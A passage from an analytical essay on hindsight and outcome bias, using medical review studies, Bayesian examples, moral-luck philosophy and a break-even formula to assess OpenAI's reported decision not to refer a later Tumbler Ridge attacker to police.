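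The rise of 28 points shows that the ending itself had a large effect on the ratings. Patients with permanent injuries may have received worse care, but if that alone explained their low ratings, the ratings should have stayed low after the researchers softened the ending. Instead, they rose almost as much as the ratings of other files fell when the researchers made the ending worse.

The experiment can't show which rating was right. Every patient was harmed, so the anaesthesiologists may have been too harsh about the permanent injuries, too forgiving about the temporary ones, or both.

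### When the patient goes home and dies

A study by Banham-Hall and Stevens (2019) is closer to the decision OpenAI made, because the doctors in its cases assessed a worrying patient and sent the patient home. The emergency-medicine blog St Emlyn's reprints the abstract and appraises the study in *Hindsight bias in Emergency Medicine* (2019). Ninety-three doctors read three short cases, about a swollen leg, a headache and chest pain, as if preparing for a hospital review meeting. In the version they read, each patient either recovered fully or died soon after discharge. The reviewing doctors then scored the care before discharge from 1 to 5.

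Doctors scored the care of the patient with the swollen leg as good if the patient recovered and poor if the patient died the next day. In the headache case, a bad outcome lowered the score from adequate to poor. The outcome made no clear difference in the chest pain case. It influenced senior doctors' scores as much as junior doctors'.

St Emlyn's points out that the study was small, seems to have recruited from a single institution, and recorded little about the participants beyond their seniority. Banham-Hall and Stevens call the effect hindsight bias, but a quality score alone can't distinguish it from outcome bias.

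Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, measured both outcome bias and hindsight bias. They gave 191 Dutch doctors, mostly emergency physicians, four cases designed to show care ranging from excellent to poor. Doctors read each case with a good ending, a bad ending or no ending, then rated the care and estimated how likely a bad outcome had been.

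| Case (quality of care by design) | Measure | Good ending | No ending | Bad ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headache (excellent) | Estimated chance of a bad outcome | 7.4% | 6.6% | 8.0% |
| Abdominal pain (good) | Doctors who rated the care adequate | 88% | 84% | 44% |
| | Estimated chance of a bad outcome | 20.0% | 14.9% | 32.4% |
| Trauma (below average) | Doctors who rated the care adequate | 43% | 31% | 9% |
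| | Estimated chance of a bad outcome | 31.5% | 32.1% | 43.5% |
| Chest pain (poor) | Doctors who rated the care adequate | 24% | 8% | 5% |
| | Estimated chance of a bad outcome | 38.2% | 49.2% | 62.2% |

In three of the four cases, doctors who read a bad ending thought worse of the care and thought the bad outcome had been more likely. In the headache case, the ending made no significant difference to either judgment.

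Because one group of doctors read no ending, the results can show whether a bad outcome lowered ratings or a good one raised them, which the bypass experiments could not. In the abdominal pain case, almost all of the difference came from the bad ending. Most doctors who didn't know what happened to the patient approved of the care, and nearly as many approved when they knew the patient was fine. In the chest pain case, hardly any doctors approved when they read no ending, so a bad ending could not lower the ratings much, but three times as many approved after a good ending. That increase is uncertain because only about 60 doctors read each version. It does fit Plaum and colleagues' concern that hospitals investigating only bad outcomes will miss poor care that happened to end well.

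Plaum and colleagues suggest that doctors avoided hindsight bias in the headache case because they knew the bad outcome was rare, whichever ending they read. If so, knowing the odds well may protect a reviewer. But the headache patient also received the best care of the four, and the study can't separate the two explanations. OpenAI's critics and defenders disagree about which of these cases the review of June 2025 resembles.

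### Why a panel of experts may not help

An obvious remedy is to ask several experts and see whether they agree. Frederick Cheney, one of the three researchers on the anaesthesia experiment, described evidence on this at a 1992 meeting, which Cooper (1992) reported in *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*. Cheney's group had pairs of anaesthesiologists independently read the same malpractice claim files, then compared their verdicts on the care.

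Agreement between reviewers was fair to good across all the claims, but only slight for claims over a temporary injury. Reviewers agreed more about permanent injuries, but Cheney's group already knew that a permanent injury makes any reviewer more likely to judge the care inappropriate. Two reviewers who both lean towards "inappropriate" because they know about the brain damage will often agree, so their agreement is weak evidence about the care. Asking more experts would not remove this shared bias, because it only cancels out errors that differ from one expert to the next.

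An earlier study, *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988), looks more favourable. In it, 42 anaesthesiologists reviewed 48 reports of mishaps and agreed well beyond chance on whether the care was appropriate and whether someone had made an error. But reviewers can agree well beyond chance and still disagree about many individual files. The study also leaves open how much of the agreement came from reviewers all knowing how the cases ended.

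John Lunn, who spoke at the same meeting as Cheney, helped to run a British inquiry that collected reports of deaths within 30 days of an operation. He said the inquiry had stopped looking for the causes of anaesthetic deaths because reviewers' judgements varied so much. According to St Emlyn's, the doctors in Banham-Hall and Stevens's survey also disagreed, giving each of the three cases the full range of scores, from very poor to excellent.

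Knowing the outcome also affects reviewers who look for faulty thinking. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2016) gave eight ambiguous cases to physicians from a society for improving diagnosis and asked which cognitive biases they saw in the treating doctor's reasoning. The physicians disagreed about whether biases were present, and they reported twice as many when the ending implied that the diagnosis was wrong. A critic who reads the Tumbler Ridge file and sees complacency or wishful thinking in OpenAI's managers may likewise have inferred it from the killings.

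### How many deaths could better care have prevented?

In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, estimated that medical errors kill between 44,000 and 98,000 hospital patients a year in the United States. The estimate relied on physicians who had read patients' records and judged which deaths were preventable. Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer examined what reviewers mean by "preventable" in a 2001 paper in the medical journal *JAMA*, whose title included the phrase "preventability is in the eye of the reviewer".

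Fourteen specialists in internal medicine reviewed 111 deaths at seven American veterans' hospitals, as Patient Safety Alert reported in *New report confirms quality problems are extensive* (2001). They rated 22.7 per cent of the deaths among patients in active care as at least possibly preventable by optimal care, but only 6 per cent as probably or definitely preventable. Hayward and Hofer also asked about prognosis, and estimated that only 0.5 per cent of the patients would have been alive and mentally intact three months later with optimal care.

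The first drop, from 22.7 to 6 per cent, comes from the word "possibly", which covers even small chances. Suppose reviewers call 20 deaths possibly preventable, and in each case better care had a 10 per cent chance of saving the patient. On average, better care would have saved 20 × 0.1 = 2 of them. A headline that counts all 20 as preventable overstates the number tenfold, even if the reviewers judged every file correctly.

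Disagreement among reviewers also inflates the count of preventable deaths. Suppose better care would have prevented 10 of 1,000 deaths. If reviewers recognise 8 of those 10 and wrongly call 5 per cent of the other 990 preventable, they will report about 58 preventable deaths, nearly six times the true number, and about 50 of those will be mistakes. This happens even if no reviewer is biased, because preventable deaths are so rare that ordinary mistakes about the other deaths outnumber the correct findings. Averaging several reviews of each death reduces the problem, which was one reason Hayward and Hofer collected more than one review for many of their patients.

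Lucian Leape, who had worked on the Harvard study behind much of the official estimate, criticised the study in *How Many Medical Error Deaths Are There Really?* (Leape, 2001). He objected that elderly veterans at seven hospitals don't represent the whole country. Only 62 of the 111 patients had more than one review, and Hayward and Hofer had not assigned the reviews at random. The figure of 0.5 per cent rested on judgements about 6 per cent of the 111 patients, or about seven people. Leape also suspected a bias opposite to hindsight bias. Most physicians had by then heard the official estimate and disliked it, so some reviewers may have wanted to find that little could have been done.

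Leape also argued that it is morally indefensible to discount an error because the patient was dying anyway, and that doing so misses the purpose of a review, which is to find causes and protect the next patient. He noted that the study's 6 per cent was close to the 8 per cent in the Harvard study. The two sides therefore disagreed less about how often care fell short than about how much the failures harmed patients. Hayward told Patient Safety Alert that quality problems were extensive, but that many of the "errors" were differences of opinion about hard decisions in very sick people.

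People have called the Tumbler Ridge attack preventable in the same loose way, but the claim implies some estimate of the chance that a referral to the police would have prevented it. If there was a one in three chance that the police would have acted effectively on a referral, and a one in two chance that effective action in the summer of 2025 would still have prevented an attack in February, the overall chance was one in six. These figures are invented, and other people will choose their own. A low figure wouldn't settle the matter in OpenAI's favour, because a one in six chance of saving eight people can be a very good reason to call the police.

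The second drop in Hayward and Hofer's figures, from 6 per cent to 0.5, came largely from patients who were close to death whatever their doctors did. That reduction doesn't apply to Tumbler Ridge, where most of the victims were children.

### The tumour on last year's mammogram

In the studies above, reviewers read the same text but judged it differently. Knowing the outcome can also change what radiologists see in an image.

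Harvey and colleagues (1993), in *Previous Mammograms in Patients with Impalpable Breast-Carcinoma*, re-examined 152 earlier mammograms of 73 patients whose breast cancer had been found only on a later one. Radiologists read the earlier films both blinded, without knowing that the patient had gone on to develop cancer, and retrospectively, with the later film showing the tumour beside them.

The blinded readers found evidence of cancer in 30 of the 73 patients. They judged the last film before diagnosis normal or benign in the other 43, but the retrospective readers thought they could see cancer in 25 of those. Knowing where the tumour would appear raised the share of cancers judged visible from 41 to 75 per cent. Most of the extra findings were asymmetric densities, patches where one breast looks denser than the other. Harvey and colleagues concluded that overlooking them was not necessarily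 negligent, and might not even be a true error.

Robyn Birdwell and Debra Ikeda of Stanford University presented a larger study in 1999, reported by the radiology news site AuntMinnie in *Misses on mammo range from typical to nonspecific findings*. The study used earlier mammograms from 493 patients with cancer. An expert who compared the earlier and later films could see the cancer on the earlier one in 286 cases. Five other radiologists then read only the earlier films from those 286 cases, without knowing the outcome. In 111 cases, at least three of the five would have called the patient back for more images.

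Birdwell and Ikeda also had experts look again at 169 of the cancers that most of the blinded readers would have let pass. The experts would have recalled only 20 per cent of the patients. In the rest, they could see something on the film, but nothing specific enough to act on. So far more patients had a visible finding than had one that someone should have acted on.

Readers of the unsealed chats can fall into the same confusion. Van Rootselaar's first account contained her remark that she enjoyed her violent thoughts, so a reviewer could have found it. Whether the remark was specific enough for a referral is a separate question, and a reader who knows about the killings, like the radiologist who had the later film, is badly placed to answer it.

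Every patient in both studies had cancer, so neither study shows how often the same faint patches appear on the mammograms of healthy women. Without that figure, nobody can say how many healthy women a stricter reading would have alarmed.

### The case for starting with the worst outcomes

Hospitals still have good reason to investigate deaths. A severe outcome justifies reading a file more closely, and close reading uncovers real errors. In the 111 cases that Birdwell and Ikeda's blinded readers would have recalled, the missed cancers were mostly ordinary-looking. They averaged more than a centimetre across and tended to lie where breast cancers usually lie. Radiologists had overlooked clusters of calcium or been distracted by another spot on the film. Finding this pattern required going back over patients who turned out to have cancer. To reduce such errors, Birdwell suggested having two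 people read each film and removing distractions from the reading room.

Larger programmes have had similar results. In Norway, researchers reviewed 1,010 cancers that had appeared between two rounds of screening and judged that radiologists had missed 246 of them, about 24 per cent, at the earlier round, according to *Radiologists miss 24% of interval breast cancers they could have caught* in Radiology Business. A 2011 study by Solveig Roth Hoff and colleagues, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Reduce missed tumors*, found that reviewing such cases can improve screening and reduce missed cancers.

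Reviewers who look for fault don't always find it. English hospitals receive an alert when deaths in some category run unusually high. In a quarter of the alerts that the regulator pursued, the hospital reported that poor care might have contributed, according to *National hospital mortality surveillance system*. The hospitals were investigating themselves, which may have made them lenient. The study also warns that an alert primes reviewers to look for problems, and that nobody knows whether they would have found the same problems at hospitals without an alert, because those hospitals weren't reviewed.

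Given that warning, a review of bad outcomes can establish that a doctor overlooked a cluster of calcium, but not that the oversight was unusual or worse than what happens every day to patients who stay well. *Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients* (Brennan and colleagues, 1991) found that physicians judged severe injuries to result from negligence more often than mild ones. Careless treatment may well cause worse injuries, but physicians swayed by an injury's severity would produce the same pattern, and the anaesthesia experiment shows that severity does sway them.

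This supports a thorough investigation of OpenAI's June 2025 decision. If investigators find that no one opened the spring messages, or that the system never displayed them, that is a fault whatever happened afterwards. They would need to review other files to tell whether the company's judgement was unusually poor.

### From the patient's notes to the flagged account

Of the medical studies, *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias* (Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) most resembles the Tumbler Ridge case. The researchers took a psychiatric case from the published reports of homicide investigations in England and gave it to groups of doctors with one of three endings: the patient killed someone, the patient committed suicide, or nothing happened. The doctors then discussed the care. Group discussions can't show how large the bias is, but the doctors, like OpenAI's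 critics, had to judge how professionals handled a person who might have become violent.

Anyone who reviews a flagged account after a catastrophe works, like these doctors, from a written record of someone else's decision, usually with expert knowledge and always knowing the outcome. The medical results give good reason to expect harsher verdicts from these reviewers, from senior people as much as junior ones. How much harsher is uncertain. Doctors who weren't told how Plaum and colleagues' cases ended put the chance of a bad outcome at between 7 and 49 per cent, and killings by flagged users must be far rarer. The records differ too, because a patient's notes mostly cover what staff observed and did, whereas a chat archive holds everything the user typed, including pages that perhaps no reviewer ever opened.

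Medicine also has agreed standards of care. A reviewer can compare what a doctor did with the recognised way to investigate a swollen leg, for example. OpenAI wrote its own test for a referral, and no profession has settled what "credible and imminent" should mean in a chat log. The difference is one of degree, since Caplan and colleagues' reviewers relied on their personal sense of prudent practice, and Cheney thought that anaesthesia still needed written guidelines. But when a standard is vague, reviewers can more easily let the outcome shape their view of what it required, so the bias could well be stronger in reviews of flagged accounts than in reviews of hospital care.

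Hospitals have large comparison groups, too. NHS England's *Preventable Incidents, Survival and Mortality* (2021) describes a review of 100 randomly chosen deaths at each of 24 hospital trusts, so that notorious cases don't dominate. Other researchers have reviewed thousands of ordinary admissions, including patients who went home well. *The incidence and nature of in-hospital adverse events* covers eight such studies and found that treatment harmed a median of 9.2 per cent of patients. Reviewers thought a little under half of these events were preventable. A doctor accused of a mistake can therefore point to how often competent colleagues do the same thing.

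Even in medicine, a fair comparison group is hard to assemble. To find patients who had survived similar operations, the organisers of Lunn's inquiry took the first case on each surgeon's list every day. Cooper reports that they realised only later that many surgeons schedule their simpler cases first. Outsiders have no comparison group for flagged accounts, but OpenAI holds the files of other users it banned in 2025 and could have them reviewed alongside Van Rootselaar's.

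Finally, patients come to a hospital because they want help. When a reviewer asks whether the doctor could have done more, "more" usually means another scan or a night on the ward, for the patient's own benefit. A woman called back after a mammogram may have a frightening week, but the second look might save her life. Van Rootselaar had not asked OpenAI to assess her, and neither has any other user whose account the software flags. Doing more about these users means reporting them to the police, mainly to protect other people. The standard that Hayward and Hofer's reviewers used, "optimal care", is based on the assumption that the doctor is acting for the patient. A company deciding whether to report a user can't assume that it is acting for that user.

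## When is a bad outcome real evidence of a bad decision?

The doctors in these experiments judged care more harshly when it ended badly, but some of that harshness may have been reasonable. Case notes leave things out, so an anaesthesiologist who reads that a patient suffered a permanent injury might fairly suspect that something went wrong that the notes don't mention. Even psychologists who study outcome bias accept that people can sometimes learn about a decision from its result, though it is hard to work out how much.

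### What the decider knew and the judge doesn't

Baron and Hershey began their 1988 paper by distinguishing information that only the decider had, information that only the later judge has (usually including the outcome), and information that both have. If the decider had no private information, the outcome should not change the judge's view of the decision, which is why Baron and Hershey told their student participants the odds of surviving the bypass operation. If the decider did have private information, the outcome is a clue to what it was.

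Hershey and Baron returned to the question in *Judgment by outcomes* (1992). They wrote that the outcome can be "a valid, albeit imperfect, indicator of decision quality" when the decision-maker has, or ought to have, more information than the person judging the decision (quoted in Chris Sanchirico, *Finding Error*, 2003).

Sanchirico explains why with the example of a lawsuit over a dangerous product. A juror who learns that an accident happened should raise her estimate of how dangerous the product was, just as she would think a horse faster after it won a race. If she also believes that the manufacturer was in a position to know the danger, she should expect its estimate to have been higher the more dangerous the product was. The accident should therefore make her think it more likely that the manufacturer knew of the danger.

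He shows the size of the effect with two urns. One holds 75 red balls and 25 black, the other holds 25 red and 75 black, and a coin toss decides which one is used. Some insiders draw a ball in private and put it back. They should put the chance that the urn is mostly red at 75 per cent if the ball was red, and at 25 per cent if it was black. An outsider who didn't see the ball thinks it equally likely that the insiders saw red or black. Then someone draws a second ball from the urn in front of everybody, and it is red. The outsider should now put the chance of a mostly red urn at 75 per cent, and the chance that the insiders saw red at 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5 per cent, up from 50.

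This reasoning applies only if the decision-maker was in a position to know about the risk and is now unable or unwilling to reveal everything they knew. If the insiders show the outsider their ball, the outsider learns nothing more from the public draw about what the insiders saw.

Both conditions held for OpenAI just after the attack. Its reviewers had read messages that no outsider had seen, and a company that expects lawsuits has reasons not to describe such messages fully. Someone who knew only that OpenAI had banned the account, and that its owner later killed eight people, could reasonably suspect that the messages were worse than those on a typical banned account. This inference weakens as the chats become public. A reader who has the June 2025 messages, and knows which of them the reviewers opened, can see what the reviewers saw without inferring it from the killings.

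In a published reply to Hershey and Baron's paper, *Judgment by Outcomes*, Lipshitz (1995) accused them of a probabilistic version of "affirming the consequent", the fallacy of arguing that because rain makes the grass wet and the grass is wet, it must have rained. The charge is fair against anyone who concludes from a bad outcome alone that the decision was bad. It doesn't apply to the weaker claim that a bad outcome raises the probability that the decision was bad, which is true if bad decisions end badly more often than good ones do.

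A bad outcome can make it much more likely that a decision was bad and still leave that unlikely overall. Suppose surgeons at a hospital make 10,000 decisions to operate, of which 500 are bad, and patients die after 16 per cent of the bad decisions and 8 per cent of the good ones. That gives 80 deaths after bad decisions and 760 after good ones. A death nearly doubles the chance that the decision was bad, from 5 per cent to 9.5 per cent, but more than nine in ten of the deaths followed good decisions.

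### How strongly the evidence pointed to violence

The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* (2019) that the outcome can be informative even to a reader who has everything the reviewers had. In one of his examples, which is close to the Tumbler Ridge case, a psychiatric patient tells a therapist about thoughts of harming someone, and the therapist doesn't report the threat. Compared with people who don't know the outcome, people who learn that the patient went on to injure that person think the therapist's evidence pointed more strongly to violence.

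Hedden makes a point much like Sanchirico's about evidence that the judge hasn't seen. His more surprising argument is about evidence that the judge has seen, and it goes like this:

1. People are often unsure how strongly a body of evidence supports a conclusion.
2. Someone who learns that the evidence supports a conclusion more strongly than they had thought should become more confident of the conclusion.
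3. Relevance works in both directions. If learning A makes B more probable, then learning B makes A more probable.
4. So someone who learns that the conclusion is true should become more confident that the evidence supported it strongly.

For example, a person tries to work out from raw data how likely a chemical is to cause a rare cancer, but has forgotten part of a formula. One version of the formula gives a probability of 0.999 and the other gives 0.001, and the person has no idea which is right. If someone exposed to the chemical then gets the cancer, the first version is almost certainly right.

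The example is extreme, and the size of the justified shift depends on how unsure the person was to begin with. If *p* is the probability that the evidence supports, and a reader's opinion about *p* is spread over several values, then learning that the event happened moves the reader's average estimate from E(*p*) to

E(*p*) + Var(*p*) / E(*p*),

where Var(*p*) is the variance, a measure of how widely the reader's opinion is spread. A reader who is certain what the evidence supported should not move at all. The table shows some readers who are torn equally between two values:

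| The reader is torn between | Average estimate before | Average estimate after |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 3% | 2% | 2.5% |
| 0.1% and 10% | about 5% | about 10% |
| 0.1% and 99.9% (the cancer example) | 50% | 99.8% |

The new average can never be higher than the highest value the reader took seriously beforehand. Someone might have said in June 2025 that the chance of Van Rootselaar killing someone was between one in a thousand and one in ten. The killings justify that person in saying now that the chance was probably near one in ten, but not in saying that anyone could have seen them coming.

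The formula also gives a rough test of how much of the bias in the experiments could be rational. In Fischhoff's first experiment, telling students how the war ended raised the probability they gave that ending by about 11 points, from an average of 25 per cent. That would be justified for a student who was torn between about 9 and 41 per cent, and such uncertainty is believable in someone who has read only 150 words about an unfamiliar war. (Most of the endings were false, but the students had no way of knowing that.) The shift in the Nixon study is harder to justify. A student who had given an event a 40 per cent chance typically remembered giving it 69 per cent. For that to be rational, the student would have to be torn between having written about 6 per cent and about 74 per cent, and few people can have been so unsure of their own answer.

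Sanchirico thinks that people have no excuse for making this mistake about their own earlier estimates. *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses the same mathematics to defend them, arguing that people are often unsure what they used to think. A commenter objected that later events can't change a past opinion. That is true, but later events can still help people infer what their opinion was. The defence doesn't apply when a written record shows what they thought.

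Hedden doubts the objection that a perfectly rational person would already know what any evidence supports, and so would have nothing to learn from the outcome. Perfect logic may not settle how far to prefer, say, a simple explanation over one that fits the data better. Even a flawless reasoner might have grounds for self-doubt, for instance after hearing that someone had put a drug in their coffee that makes most people reason badly without noticing. Hedden admits that he has no conclusive argument, but the objection matters little here because the people who read chat logs are not perfect reasoners.

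Some experiments, however, rule out both of Hedden's explanations. Fischhoff's students guessed the answers of other students who had read the same passage, so there was no hidden evidence to infer. In Baron and Hershey's gamble on a fair roulette wheel, the students knew the exact odds, so there was also no doubt about what the evidence supported, yet a loss still lowered their opinion of the decision to bet. Hedden calls his defence partial and accepts that people may shift their views too far, or shift them because it flatters them. He and Sanchirico both warn that a reform designed to remove every effect of the outcome could also remove the justified part.

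### How the case came to anyone's attention

A miss can also be evidence about the threshold, but the strength of that evidence depends on how the case was selected.

In an invented example, a good threshold catches 90 per cent of attackers and a poor one catches 50 per cent. A company uses one of the two, and they seem equally likely. An auditor picks one past attacker at random and finds that the company missed this person. The chance of a miss is 10 per cent under the good threshold and 50 per cent under the poor one. Because the miss is five times as likely under the poor threshold, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the company uses it from 50 per cent to about 83 per cent.

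In a more realistic case, there are ten attackers, and an inquiry opens if the company misses at least one of them. The chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent, under the good threshold and 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9 per cent, under the poor one. A miss therefore multiplies the odds that the threshold is poor by only about 1.5, which raises the probability from 50 per cent to about 61 per cent.

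In both versions somebody learns that the company missed an attacker, and the miss may look exactly the same. The auditor's finding is informative because the auditor could easily have picked an attacker whom the company had caught. The inquiry is weaker evidence because it opens only after a miss, and with ten attackers even a good threshold will probably miss at least one. With fifty attackers, both thresholds would almost certainly produce a miss, so the opening of an inquiry would show almost nothing about whether the company's threshold was good.

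If the investigators can find out what happened with the other nine attackers, the result may even reverse:

| What the investigators learn | Chance under the good threshold | Chance under the poor threshold | Shift in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company missed an attacker picked at random | 10% | 50% | 5 to 1 towards "poor" |
| The company missed at least one of ten | 65% | 99.9% | about 1.5 to 1 towards "poor" |
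| The company missed exactly one of ten | 39% | 1% | about 40 to 1 towards "good" |

One miss in ten is what a threshold that catches 90 per cent should produce, while a threshold that catches half would usually miss about five of ten.

Tumbler Ridge became known because of a miss, so the weak shift fits the case better. The strong shift would be right only if Van Rootselaar had been the only user in the period who was going to attack anyone, and there may well have been others. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in Canadian mass shooting* (Bond, 2026) reports that Florida's attorney general is investigating OpenAI over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, where the accused gunman allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice. But outsiders can't fill in the last row of the table for OpenAI. They don't know how many of its users planned attacks, and they can't count the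 attackers it caught, because a referral that prevents an attack looks like a false alarm.

The example is simplified because it treats the attackers as independent and defines a "good" threshold as one with high sensitivity. A company could catch every attacker by reporting all its users to the police, so high sensitivity alone doesn't mean a threshold is well chosen.

### The employees who wanted to call the police

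The best answer to a charge of hindsight is that someone made the same criticism before the catastrophe, as some OpenAI employees reportedly did in June 2025. Their dissent shows that a person reviewing the file at the time could find it alarming enough to call the police.

A staff warning is stronger evidence if staff rarely urged referrals for harmless users. Suppose that 1,000 accounts a year reach OpenAI's investigators, that one of those users will go on to kill, and that the investigators have an 80 per cent chance of urging a referral for that user. If they also urge referrals for 5 of the 999 others, a user they want to refer has about a one in seven chance of being the killer. If they urge referrals for 200 of the others, the chance is about one in 250. Both are higher than the one in 1,000 chance for the average user under review, but managers would have much less excuse for overruling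 a one in seven warning. Even a one in 250 chance might justify a referral, depending on how the harm of a false alarm compares with that of a massacre.

Selection bias affects this argument too. The press learned about the debate because of the killings and has no reason to report similar debates about users who harmed no one. About a dozen employees reportedly discussed the account. If each of twelve people had an independent 10 per cent chance of wanting to refer any borderline user, at least one would want to in 72 per cent of borderline cases. Colleagues influence one another, so the true figure could be quite different, but a single dissenter in a group that size would not be unusual.

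A recommendation from the whole investigations team would be much stronger evidence, and the plaintiffs allege there was one. According to Bond, they also allege that the executives who overruled the team worked in global affairs, the department responsible for public relations. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denies that the head of that department took part in the decision. The most important disputed fact about that month may be whether "some employees" or "the team" is the right description, and internal documents should be able to settle it.

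It also matters what the employees were objecting to. According to the complaints, the investigators found that the conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people". OpenAI's test at the time required a threat to be both credible and imminent. If the investigators thought the threat was both, they disagreed with management about how to apply the test. If they thought it was credible but not imminent, and wanted to call the police anyway, they were objecting to the test itself.

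### Moral luck

So far the outcome has mattered only as evidence of something else, such as what was in the file or how good the threshold was. Many people, including most of the participants Aiyer and colleagues asked, think it also matters in its own right. Philosophers call this the problem of moral luck, after a 1976 symposium between Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel.

*Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (Kneer and Skoczeń, 2023) introduces the problem with two careful drivers, Frank and Su. A child jumps in front of Frank's car and dies, while Su gets to work without incident. If people are responsible only for what they control, a principle usually credited to Kant, then Frank deserves no more blame than Su. Yet many people feel that he does. Nagel thought the principle was hard to give up but equally hard to follow, because our circumstances and characters are also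 largely beyond our control. On his view, if we discount everything people don't control, there may be nothing left to blame anyone for.

Williams used the term "agent-regret" for what a driver feels when he kills a child through no fault of his own. No bystander feels it, and we would think less of the driver if he didn't. Kwon may have had this in mind when he told Bond that his staff might face "a decision that they'll think about for the rest of their lives". Outsiders shouldn't treat this kind of regret as an admission of fault.

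Kneer and Skoczeń studied why people blame someone more when bad luck makes a decision turn out badly. In their first experiment, 169 people read about a farmer, Ms Russel, who houses fruit pickers by a river that flooded two years earlier. This year she expects no flood and spends the flood protection money on the workers' kitchens instead. In one version the river stays low, and in the other an unforeseen storm floods the houses and kills a worker and his two children.

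People who read about the flood thought that it had been more likely (*d* = 0.66), that Ms Russel was more negligent (0.61), and that she deserved more blame (0.70) and much more punishment (1.18). Kneer and Skoczeń estimated that nearly all of the outcome's effect on blame came through the other judgements. People who knew about the flood thought that she'd had less reason to expect a dry year, so they considered her more negligent and blamed her more. Once the analysis allowed for those judgements, the outcome had no significant effect of its own on blame. The other judgements accounted for only about a third of the effect on punishment.

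This kind of analysis can't show which judgement came first, and a participant who already wanted to blame Ms Russel might have raised their probability estimate to match. Another of their experiments deals with that problem better. Participants read the same story, but with an expert witness who testified that the chance of a flood had been 5 per cent. The two groups then no longer differed significantly on probability or negligence, and the effect on blame fell by nearly half, to 0.38. So inflated probabilities probably explain much but not all of the extra blame. Even after the expert's testimony, though, more than half of the participants put the chance above 5 per cent.

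When another 84 people compared a lucky farmer and an unlucky one side by side, about four in five gave both the same probability, to within five points. More than 60 per cent gave them the same blame, but only 49 per cent gave them the same punishment. Kneer and Machery had earlier found, in *No luck for moral luck*, that most people treat the lucky and the unlucky alike when comparing them directly. If so, the philosophers' puzzle of moral luck rests on an intuition that most people don't share on reflection, although a survey can't settle whether most people are right.

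Kneer and Skoczeń take the side-by-side results as evidence that the higher probabilities in the first experiment were a mistake, because people abandon them when they see both cases. But Hedden's argument predicts the same result. Someone who reads only about the flood has learned something about the river, while someone who reads that the same situation led to a flood on one farm and none on the other has no reason to give the two farms different odds. Nobes and colleagues (2023), who also found that worse outcomes increase blame mainly by making people seem more negligent, discuss both hindsight bias and rational updating as possible explanations.

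Suppose that in June 2025 OpenAI's managers had read another file as alarming as the one in the Tumbler Ridge case, had again decided not to refer the user, and nothing had happened. Anyone who accepts the principle of control must blame them equally for both decisions. A critic who doesn't care about the harmless case is not really blaming them for how they decided.

There may still be practical reasons to punish people more when the harm is worse. Baron and Hershey point out that it is usually hard to find out what someone knew, and that severe harm is some evidence of negligence. They add that a general rule of this kind might set a clearer precedent for others.

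### Judging the rule, its application and the people

"OpenAI got it wrong" can mean that its referral rule was bad, that its staff applied the rule badly, or that somebody there deserves blame. The killings count differently as evidence for each of these claims.

Whether the rule was good depends on how it performed across all the accounts it covered, including the false alarms it avoided. The killings are one miss, and they came to light because they were a miss, so they are weak evidence that the rule was bad. A good rule will sometimes miss a killer even when everyone applies it perfectly. Someone can still argue that the imminence requirement was a mistake, but the argument has to rest on the rule's likely harms and benefits, and that argument would have been just as strong in January 2026.

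Whether the staff applied the rule well depends on whether the June messages showed a credible and imminent threat. As long as those messages are secret, the killings are a reason to suspect that the threat was credible. But the killings came eight months after the review, which is a reason to doubt that it was imminent. People who cite the outcome against OpenAI rarely mention this delay. The delay doesn't prove that the threat wasn't imminent, because Van Rootselaar might have been close to acting in June and then put it off.

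Blame depends on what particular people knew, what they could control and why they acted. A reviewer who correctly applied a bad rule may deserve no blame, but the executive who wrote it may deserve a lot if there was reason at the time to know it was bad. The killings are not evidence of anyone's motive. If managers overruled their investigators to protect the company's image, as the plaintiffs allege and OpenAI denies, that was equally wrong whether or not Van Rootselaar went on to hurt anyone.

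What OpenAI owes the people of Tumbler Ridge is a separate question from whether it is to blame. A careful driver who hits a child may owe the family an apology and help with the medical bills, and the amount of help depends on the child's injuries rather than his driving.

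## How should a threshold for a very rare event be chosen?

Reviewers who decide whether to refer a user to the police can't know whether that user will hurt anyone. Decision theory still offers a way to set the threshold. It requires estimates of how likely the harm is, how much a referral would help, and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### The break-even probability

The calculation uses four quantities:

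- *p* is the probability that the user will cause the harm if nobody intervenes.
- *q* is the chance that a referral would prevent it.
- *H* is the cost of the harm.
- *C* is the cost of a false alarm.

If the user is dangerous, a referral avoids a cost of *q* × *H* on average. If the user is harmless, it causes a cost of *C*. The company should therefore refer the user when

*p* × *q* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

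The two sides are equal when *p* is *C* / (*C* + *q* × *H*), which is the break-even probability.

Suppose a massacre is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, and a referral has a one in five chance of preventing it. The break-even probability is then 1/201, or about 0.5 per cent. Anyone who accepts these figures should want the police to hear about a user with a 1 per cent chance of committing a massacre, even though 99 out of 100 such users would never do it. Other figures give quite different answers:

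| Harm compared with a false alarm (*H*/*C*) | Chance that a referral prevents it (*q*) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 20% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 20% | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 4.8% |

A referral that the police will probably ignore needs much stronger evidence to justify it. Two people can agree about everything Van Rootselaar wrote and still disagree about whether OpenAI should have reported her, because they disagree about how likely the police were to act.

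OpenAI's test requires an attack to be imminent, whereas the formula has no separate term for imminence and reflects it only through *p* and *q*. Someone who plans to attack tomorrow has less time to change their mind, and police can do more when they know the date and place, if the warning reaches them in time. A likely attack that is still months away could justify a referral under the formula but fail OpenAI's test.

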